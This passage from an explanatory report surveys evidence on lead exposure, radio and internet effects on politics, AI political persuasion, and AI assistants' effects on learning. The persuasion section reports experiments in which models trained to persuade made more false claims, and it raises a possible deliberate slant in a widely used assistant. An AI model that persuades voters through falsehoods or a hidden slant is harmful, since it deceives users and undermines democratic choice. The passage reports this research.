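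Lead is a poor explanation for Rome's fall. Lead pollution was high during the empire's most prosperous two centuries, because a rich empire mined a great deal of silver. DRI's *Lead Pollution Likely Caused Widespread IQ Declines in Ancient Rome* (2025), a summary from McConnell's institute, notes that pollution dropped with the Antonine Plague, which began in 165. The last western emperor lost his throne about three centuries later, in 476, and the eastern half of the empire survived for almost a thousand more years. American children in the late 1970s also had over four times as much lead in their blood as is estimated for the Romans, and their country did not collapse. McConnell and colleagues wonder whether lead had weakened people's immune systems before the plague, but they offer little direct evidence beyond the timing.

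### Lead today

The most harmful exposure now occurs in poorer countries. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues report in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning* that around half of the children in low-income countries have elevated blood lead. About 85% of the lead produced worldwide goes into batteries, and unlicensed workshops often break up old ones with few precautions. Around half of all countries still allow lead paint. In Bangladesh, traders coloured turmeric with a lead compound until a national campaign ended the practice.

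Chen and colleagues estimate that childhood lead exposure costs the world 3.4 trillion dollars a year in lost earnings, or just over 2% of its output. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 780 billion to 4.9 trillion. The main estimate uses a reanalysis of Lanphear and colleagues' data. Sell and colleagues rate that reanalysis as having a high risk of bias, and its effect is about a third larger than their own, so the true cost is probably lower. The uncertainty matters most for rich countries, where most children have little lead in their blood. Under the most cautious assumptions, the estimated loss of lifetime earnings falls from 4.2% to 0.4% in Europe, but only from 12.3% to 5.3% in Africa.

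### Crime, mental health and stability

If lead made societies less stable, the effect would most likely show in crime. Violent crime in the United States rose for decades and then fell sharply in the 1990s, about 20 years after children's exposure to lead began to fall. Children with more lead in their blood also tend to be more impulsive and aggressive. In Cincinnati, researchers followed 250 people from before birth into their early twenties. Each extra 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood at age six was associated with about 50% more arrests for violent offences, according to *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*.

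Reyes compared states where lead exposure fell at different speeds and concluded that taking lead out of petrol had reduced violent crime by 56% between 1992 and 2002. Recorded violent crime fell by only about 35%, so the estimate can be right only if other influences were pushing crime up. Reyes found no significant effect on property crime and mixed results for murder. According to the 2013 review *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, other researchers who compared crime rates with lead levels disagreed about which crimes were affected. One found an effect on every type of crime, and another found none on murder.

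Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, combined 542 estimates from 24 studies. They found signs of *publication bias*, the tendency to publish striking results more often than dull ones, which makes the published average too high. After correcting for this, they estimated that the fall in lead accounted for 7–28% of the fall in American homicide, according to the final version in Higney's thesis. An earlier draft reported that the effect almost vanished in studies based on natural experiments, but Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as showing the opposite, so the overall estimate is safer to rely on.

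Sweden's phase-out of leaded petrol is one of the better natural experiments, because lead levels fell faster in some places than in others. In *Childhood Lead Exposure and Criminal Behavior*, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2014) found that the phase-out reduced crime by 7–14%, with no further benefit once exposure was low enough. In the published version, which followed 800,000 children, Grönqvist and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the effect to traits other than intelligence. Lead probably increased crime, but by much less than Reyes's figure suggests.

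McFarland, Hauer and Reuben later used the same method to estimate the effect on mental health. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* reports that they found more depression, anxiety and attention disorders, with the largest effect on people born between 1965 and 1980. Reuben compared the effect on most people to a low-grade fever. These estimates share the weaknesses of the IQ figures because they also rely on inferred blood levels and a borrowed dose-response relationship.

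The United States, Japan and western Europe used leaded petrol for decades without a breakdown. Their courts, schools and elections kept doing what people relied on them for, and measured intelligence even rose. The psychologist James Flynn showed in the 1980s that Americans' IQ scores had gone up by about 3 points a decade since the 1930s, probably because of better schooling, nutrition and health. A loss of 5 points therefore cancelled less than two decades of improvement, and no parent or teacher saw scores fall. Blood lead is now so low in rich countries that recent falls in school test scores there must have other causes.

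Almost every industrial country used leaded petrol at the same time, which limits the comparison. If lead made voters a little more impulsive or governments a little less competent everywhere, there is no unexposed country to compare them with.

### Half a century of doubt

The first warnings came in 1924, when workers making tetraethyl lead at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began having convulsions and five died. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts. The federal government held a hearing that May. Its expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and companies resumed sales.

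The industry then paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a certain level. Bridbord and Hanson write that companies could stop scientists they funded from publishing, and that most studies before the 1970s favoured the industry. Doctors also had an honest reason for doubt, because the severely poisoned children they saw had usually eaten flakes of lead paint. Some feared that a campaign against petrol would draw money away from the problem of lead paint.

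Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, undermined Kehoe's argument. While measuring the age of the Earth in the 1950s, Patterson found that lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors, so the levels Kehoe called normal were common but not natural. Patterson lost funding from the oil industry, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on airborne lead. Bridbord and Hanson recall concern at the time that the members' affiliations meant the panel was not independent.

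Bridbord and Hanson were new to the US Environmental Protection Agency when they drafted its first rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the head of the agency that lead was an essential mineral for growth. Companies warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery shut, supposedly because of it. The agency issued the rule in December 1973, after environmental campaigners won a court order forcing it to decide. That was 48 years after Henderson's warning, whereas governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs.

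By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new limits on other exhaust gases. American refiners cut the lead in petrol by 99% between 1975 and 1990, and the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 18 µg/dL in 1976 to 2.8 in 1991, according to Reyes. Other countries followed, many with help from a UN-led partnership. Algeria was the last to stop using leaded petrol in cars, in 2021, though small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

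The phase-out protected later children, but doctors have no way to undo lead's effect on earlier ones whose brains have finished growing. McFarland and colleagues project that Americans alive in 2030 will still have lost an average of about 2 IQ points, and that this average loss will keep falling mainly because the most exposed people will die.

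## Radio, mobile internet and trust in government

A broadcasting network can push people in opposite directions depending on what it broadcasts, whereas lead harmed children's brains wherever they absorbed it. German radio reduced the Nazi party's vote until Hitler's government took over broadcasting in January 1933, and then increased it. Research on television, mobile internet and social media has also found effects that vary with the content and the country. Most of these effects are modest, and some may not be harmful, because a corrupt government may never have deserved the trust it lost.

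### German radio before and after January 1933

German stations began broadcasting in 1923. A year later the interior minister, Karl Jarres, warned that radio could give someone uncontrolled influence over the masses, and the state took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news. From 1926 the rules kept politics off the air. That changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other nationalists forced a referendum on Germany's war reparations and the government responded with political programmes that favoured its side. Over the next three years the government gave the Communists no airtime and the Nazis almost none.

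Hitler had no access to radio before he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He then spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. Nazi officials made 28 radio appearances during that campaign, compared with four in the previous ten years.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in 958 districts from each transmitter's position and power and the surrounding terrain. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with strong and weak signals. Engineers had put the transmitters near big cities, which voted differently from the countryside, so the researchers mainly compared each district with its own earlier results. Radio also showed no effect on votes cast before the political programmes began, as expected if the method works.

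They estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, which would have put them close behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%. In March 1933 the Nazis would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasting therefore account for about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933.

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in 1933 that without radio it "would not have been possible for us to take power". The estimates don't support his claim. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, a year into the Depression, even though radio was reducing the party's support. The vote had fallen from its peak by the time conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. By the March 1933 election, the government had also arrested Communist leaders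 and suspended most civil liberties, so radio was one of several advantages.

The Weimar government made the takeover easier. In the second half of 1932 it put the regional stations under the interior ministry and ordered them to give ministers an hour of airtime a day, so the network was already under state direction when Hitler's government inherited it.

Once the dictatorship was secure, the effect of its broadcasts seems to have depended on a city's history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues looked at deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours, and at antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A stronger radio signal went with more deportations and letters mainly in cities with a history of antisemitism, and with fewer in cities without one. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without punishment, they should not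 have had the opposite effect anywhere, so some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other. One measure of a city's history is whether its people attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. That is a very distant proxy, although votes for extreme nationalists in 1924 gave a similar pattern.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government after somebody shot down the president's plane. Over the next three months, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

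Rwanda's hills blocked RTLM's radio signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) mapped reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. The comparison is between villages in the same commune, or district, and adjusts for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happened to stand in the way. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference to the violence.

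Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, or 10% of all those prosecuted. The station's share of the deaths could be higher or lower. RTLM also affected people who could not hear it. It added about 6,000 militia members in villages with reception and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages, probably because local leaders who had heard the broadcasts recruited others.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor guide to who was listening. Rwandans listened in bars and at work, and farmers may well have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding radio reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions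 of the number of prosecutions. Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes instead of villages and found no significant link between RTLM and the killing.

These objections make the figure of 10% less certain, but they are weaker than they look. If people in villages without reception heard RTLM anyway, the comparison would tend to understate its influence. A factor might explain a tenth of participation and still improve predictions too little to notice. The communes with the best reception were mostly in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived, but comparing villages within a commune was meant to remove that kind of difference. Danning worked for an American free-speech campaign group, which has an interest in the answer, but his points about listening habits still deserve attention.

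A more serious problem is that the power of the transmitters is disputed. Yanagizawa-Drott relied on government records that listed the one on Mount Muhe at 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the one in the capital, Kigali. But Straus reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that a Rwandan technician told the international tribunal the Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the map of who could hear RTLM is wrong for much of the country.

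Straus instead surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. Most had joined after somebody approached them in person, often a local official or a group of violent men. Prisoners may lie, but they had an obvious motive to blame the radio, and few did. Straus also notes that RTLM's most extreme surviving broadcasts date from after mid-May, when most of the victims were already dead. The timing of the broadcasts is weaker evidence, because only four of the 34 transcripts are known to come from the worst month.

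The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. If RTLM mainly emboldened a few leaders, who then went from house to house, most of their recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had brought them in. Straus concludes that radio had a real but marginal effect, and gives more weight to the civil war, the long history of ethnic categories and a state that could mobilise people in every village. The Rwandan state was still functioning in 1994, in that officials gave orders and people obeyed them, but for Tutsi the institutions that should have protected them had broken down completely.

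### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Radio carries a few voices to many listeners, and a government can seize the transmitters. The mobile internet lets citizens publish as well as receive information. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for people to browse freely and share videos by phone. They combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Coverage reached some regions of a country years before others, so they could compare changes in opinion across regions.

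In the average region, 39% of the population gained access to 3G over the decade. As a result, the share of people with confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If the effect grows in proportion to coverage, a region that went from no 3G to full coverage would have lost

2.5 / 0.39 ≈ 6.4 percentage points

Confidence in government started to fall only after 3G arrived. The older 2G network, which could carry calls and texts but not videos, did not have this effect. 3G also did not change what people thought of their local police, whose work they could see for themselves.

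Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrument, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz to study the printing press. Lightning damages phone masts and so slows the spread of 3G, especially in poorer countries, but it should not otherwise change anyone's opinion of the government. The estimated effect was about two and a half times as large as in the ordinary comparison for the same countries. The researchers suggest that people in regions where lightning slowed the spread of 3G had less information to begin with, so new information affected them more. But the larger estimate could also mean that lightning is related to something else about those regions, so the smaller one is safer.

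The effect varied widely between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on confidence in government, even though more people went online. The effect was largest where the internet was uncensored but the government controlled the press and television. Confidence rose in the eight least corrupt countries, which include Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom.

People seem to have been learning about real corruption. Guriev and colleagues used an index of how much attention one set of country reports gave to corruption each year. When the index rose by a typical amount, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions with no 3G, it fell by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

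### When losing trust is a correction

If voters learn that a minister has been stealing, their trust falls because they know more. Their earlier confidence was mistaken, and it helped the minister more than it helped them. Similarly, in the countries that censor the internet, confidence held up partly because people could not learn what their rulers were doing. High trust in surveys therefore can't show that a government is working well.

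Even so, justified distrust can do harm. People who distrust the government because of a corrupt minister may also cooperate less with an honest tax office or vaccination programme, which needs their help. Whether the loss of trust helps depends largely on whether voters can act on it. It seems to have helped in Malaysia, where faster internet contributed to ending a corrupt coalition's 40-year hold on power, according to research that Guriev and colleagues cite.

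The European evidence is harder to judge. Using data from 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, Guriev and colleagues estimated that a decade of 3G expansion reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing, and turnout fell by 2 points. If voters had only been learning which politicians were corrupt, some of those other parties should have benefited. Anger, false stories or a style of politics that suits short videos may explain the difference, but the researchers could not test these separately. Populists in office also lost votes when 3G arrived, so the technology did not simply favour populists.

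Elections exist so that people can remove governments they dislike, so a vote for a populist party does not in itself damage an institution. Damage would begin if the winners weakened the courts or the press that could expose them in turn, or if voters stopped believing that any government could be honest, but the 3G study does not measure either of these.

### Italian television, children and populist voting

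Researchers have traced how television in Italy affected people's ability to reason and, through that, how they voted. Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s, about a decade before he entered politics. It showed light entertainment and films almost all day and had no news programmes until 1991. By 1985 about half of Italians could receive it well, mostly through transmitters he had acquired along with local stations.

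In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) compared towns that received Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that received it afterwards. They calculated how strong each town's signal would have been on flat ground, and used the difference that hills and mountains made. Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, gained just under 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994 where the early signal was stronger. The gap lasted for five elections and disappeared in 2013, when the same towns gave extra votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with very different policies.

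One percentage point of the vote is small, but it can decide close contests. Durante and colleagues estimate that without the early broadcasts, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 constituency seats that the two main coalitions contested in 1994.

The effect came almost entirely from people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the ages at which Italians watched the most television. The older viewers grew attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. The children seem to have been affected differently, since as adults those with a stronger early Mediaset signal took less interest in politics and scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy.

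These test results come from a survey of only 4,598 adults of all ages, and the literacy result could be due to chance. Military records cover a much larger sample of 1.36 million young men who were aged 7 to 12 in 1985. Those with a stronger early signal scored 0.02 to 0.05 points lower on a seven-point scale of general intelligence. The harm was greatest at the bottom of the scale, where the share who scored too low to serve rose by at least 0.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. Television probably held some children back, but most of them lost far less than the survey suggests.

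The last step, from weaker skills to populist votes, is the least certain. Durante and colleagues show that Forza Italia and the Five Star Movement did best among less educated voters, and that Berlusconi used simpler words than his rivals. Both facts fit their explanation, but neither shows that a particular viewer voted for Berlusconi because of poor numeracy. Italy's elections also kept working, since Berlusconi lost in 1996 and voters removed him from office in 2006.

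### Social media feeds

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*. Most of the studies on political participation and knowledge found that heavier users of digital media took part in politics more and knew more about it, particularly in autocracies and new democracies. Heavier users also tended to trust political institutions less, and in established democracies digital media use was often associated with more populism and polarisation. Most of the studies measured only correlations, and people who already distrust the government may spend more time online.

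Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found much smaller effects. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, changed what tens of thousands of volunteers saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports that users who saw posts in chronological order for three months, instead of posts chosen by an algorithm, spent less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, and found little change in how they felt about the other party or whether they thought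 the election legitimate.

These results are good evidence that using a different feed for a few months does not transform an adult's politics. They can't rule out slower effects. They also can't rule out effects on a whole society, because everyone else's feed stayed the same and politicians and newspapers went on competing for attention online. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment contained less misinformation than usual.

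Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers during the 2024 American campaign, so they did not need the company's cooperation. For ten days, some volunteers saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and others saw more. Each change moved people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of the usual change in American attitudes, but nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

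In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held more conservative views on some current issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may explain why the 2020 experiments found so little effect from turning off the algorithm, since most of their volunteers had already used an algorithmic feed for years.

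### Persuasion by AI

A chatbot can write a different argument for each voter and reply to objections. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, in conversations about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the models that did this best also made more false claims.

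Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with voters before real elections, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

A shift on such a scale is not a vote. Most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one, and participants in an experiment have agreed to sit through the conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gets 5% of its opponent's voters to talk to its chatbot, and that 3% of those change their vote. The opponent then loses

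0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%

of its voters, which would matter only in a very close race. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching people, and put the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot at 48 to 74 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars for ordinary campaigning. That would make AI a somewhat cheaper way of doing what campaigns already do, provided they could use it on a large scale.

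Persuasion by an assistant that people already consult every day is a different case, because its maker would not have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues show how much training can change how persuasive a model is. Nobody has measured how a deliberate slant in a widely used assistant would affect an election.

### Who controls the medium

The German and Rwandan evidence strongly suggests that it matters who decides what a medium carries. In Germany the political effect of radio reversed within weeks, while the transmitters stayed in place. Durante and colleagues cite research which found that NTV, an independent Russian television channel, reduced support for Vladimir Putin's side in areas that could receive it. Printing was harder to take over because hundreds of workshops operated under rival governments. A radio network, a social media feed or an AI model has a single operator,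 so whoever takes control of it can change what millions of people see or hear at once.

There is less evidence about whether strong institutions protect a society, because researchers cannot run experiments that randomly give some countries honest courts. The countries where 3G raised confidence in government were also rich, and most had a free press. Still, it is plausible that strong institutions help. Weimar governments had ruled by presidential decree since 1930, so the practice of settling matters in parliament was already weak when Hitler took office. In Rwanda, the people who ran the state wanted the killing. In Italy, by contrast, a similar study found an effect of about one percentage point of the vote, and the opposition could win the next election.

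West Germany rebuilt its broadcasting with the experience of 1933 in mind. The western Allies helped set up separate regional stations under councils drawn from parties, churches, unions and other groups, so that no government could give them orders. In 1961 the Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from starting a national television channel under federal control.

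## AI assistants and human skill

People use AI assistants to write essays, solve equations and fix computer programs. When they hand over a task, they stop practising it. This can weaken a skill without harming the brain, unlike lead, which harmed children's brains directly. In several recent experiments, people who had let AI do the work did worse afterwards without it. In others, people learned more with AI than without it, often because it explained things or gave them exercises. Nobody has yet shown that a whole population has lost an ability this way.

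### How help removes practice

To add 3/5 and 1/4, a pupil has to find a common denominator, turn the fractions into 12/20 and 5/20, and add them to get 17/20. A pupil who asks a chatbot gets the same answer, and the teacher can't tell from it who did the sum. But the pupil who did the sum has practised finding a common denominator, and had a chance to go wrong and find out why. Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, does little harm to someone who already knows fractions well, but a beginner misses the practice that would have taught the skill.

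AI help may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons. People who get used to answers within seconds may find ordinary effort slow and tiresome, and so be more likely to ask for help again. And people who never struggle through a hard problem don't find out that they can. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments measured how often people gave up, not why.

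### Three experiments on fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use a chatbot for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Everyone could skip problems, and everyone was paid the same regardless of how many they got right.

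The researchers then repeated the experiment with better controls and ran a third version with reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, which everyone attempted without AI.

| Experiment | Recruits | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
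| Fractions, better controlled | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers wanted to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. That removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, who could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The remaining AI group therefore probably contained more people who were bad at fractions than the remaining control group.

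A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them were still among the 185 people left in the AI group. Suppose, with an invented figure, that those 44 solved 10% of the final problems. The other 141 must then have solved

(185 × 57% − 44 × 10%) / 141 ≈ 72%

which is almost the same as the controls' 74%. The exclusions alone could explain nearly the whole gap.

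In the repeat, everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them, about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. Controls also had a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so the change of screen can't explain the result. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is the best estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping could be due to chance. The gap in reading was larger, but it comes from only 168 people after exclusions, with three questions each.

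Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the repeat how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who ignored the chatbot. People chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start, so these results don't show that asking for answers made them do worse. The people who ignored it did much better than the controls, who solved 77%, although neither group had any help from AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems.

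The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years of use. Some people who had just lost the chatbot may also have become impatient with a dull task that paid nothing extra for trying.

### Pupils, programmers and doctors

An experiment in Turkey provides better evidence on the effects of direct answers, because Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) chose which kind of help each pupil got. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly a thousand high-school pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a tutor version that gave hints, or only their usual materials, such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15% of the year's curriculum.

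The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the controls during practice, and those with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the controls, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the controls. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against treating the tutor result as a benefit, since the hints prevented most of the harm but did not improve what pupils could do alone. The tutor also had teachers' notes on each problem and made fewer mistakes, which may explain part of the difference between the tutor and chatbot groups.

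Adults who are learning something new at work can learn less when they use AI, too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half scored about 4 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards, and were not clearly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

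On average, the programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored 65% or more, and those who relied on it to write or repair their code scored below 40%. But these groups had two to seven members each, and the programmers had again chosen how to work. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the main result runs against his employer's interest. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents that carry out a whole task, because their users do not have to think of questions.

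Experienced doctors could also lose a skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots, according to The Hospitalist. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

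The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats such before-and-after comparisons as a signal that needs testing, because other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software,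 then fell to 36.3% without it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear difference between that final rate and the initial one.

The Norwegian results suggest that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors, but they don't rule out a smaller one. They also don't cover polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to miss. The evidence about less experienced doctors is limited, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

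Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off overall. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which similar software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The patients harmed would be those whose doctor had come to depend on the software and then had to work without it.

### When AI helps people learn

The strongest evidence that AI can build skill comes from a much longer trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters. Teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, including coaches that asked questions, exam practice, and role-play with simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes started using the tools immediately and which waited a term, then compared each class's exam results with those of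 earlier years, mostly using supervised exams on paper.

Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The plausible range is wide, from roughly the 52nd to the 72nd, because the researchers randomised classes rather than students and had exam results for only 44 class-terms during the experiment. The teachers had also put a lot of thought into their courses, which may explain some of the gain. Students in the waiting classes were probably using ordinary chatbots. The trial is therefore good evidence for AI that a teacher has adapted to a course, but it doesn't show what happens when students use a chatbot as they please.

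In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance.

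Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Excluding the students who admitted to this cuts the effect roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the gain measured then is more trustworthy, though it is smaller and less precise.

These students benefited from an ordinary chatbot, whereas Liu's recruits and the Turkish pupils did worse after using one. One likely reason is that most of these students asked it for explanations. They also spent a larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing. They could win money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to learn, while Liu's recruits had none. The tasks also differed. A chatbot's explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people learn to work with fractions mainly by practising.

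Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. That average covers very different tools, some of which withhold answers. In their own experiment, the few students who had ChatGPT write their essay got higher marks for it, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. Students who mainly asked for explanations were still somewhat ahead of the controls on the later test. But the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the difference may come from the students themselves.

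### Test scores across countries

If chatbots were already reducing young people's skills, international tests might show it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In the 2025 results, published in September 2026, average reading scores in OECD countries were 28 points lower than in 2015, and 20 points is roughly a year of learning.

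Chatbots can't be the main cause, because much of the decline came before them. Reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025 (Schleicher, 2026, *PISA 2025*), so the other 14 points of the decline had occurred by the 2022 test. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after pupils in most countries had taken that test.

The decline did get faster, from about 2 points a year to nearly 5. If it had continued at the earlier rate, scores would have fallen by 6 points between 2022 and 2025 anyway. That leaves

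14 − 6 = 8 points

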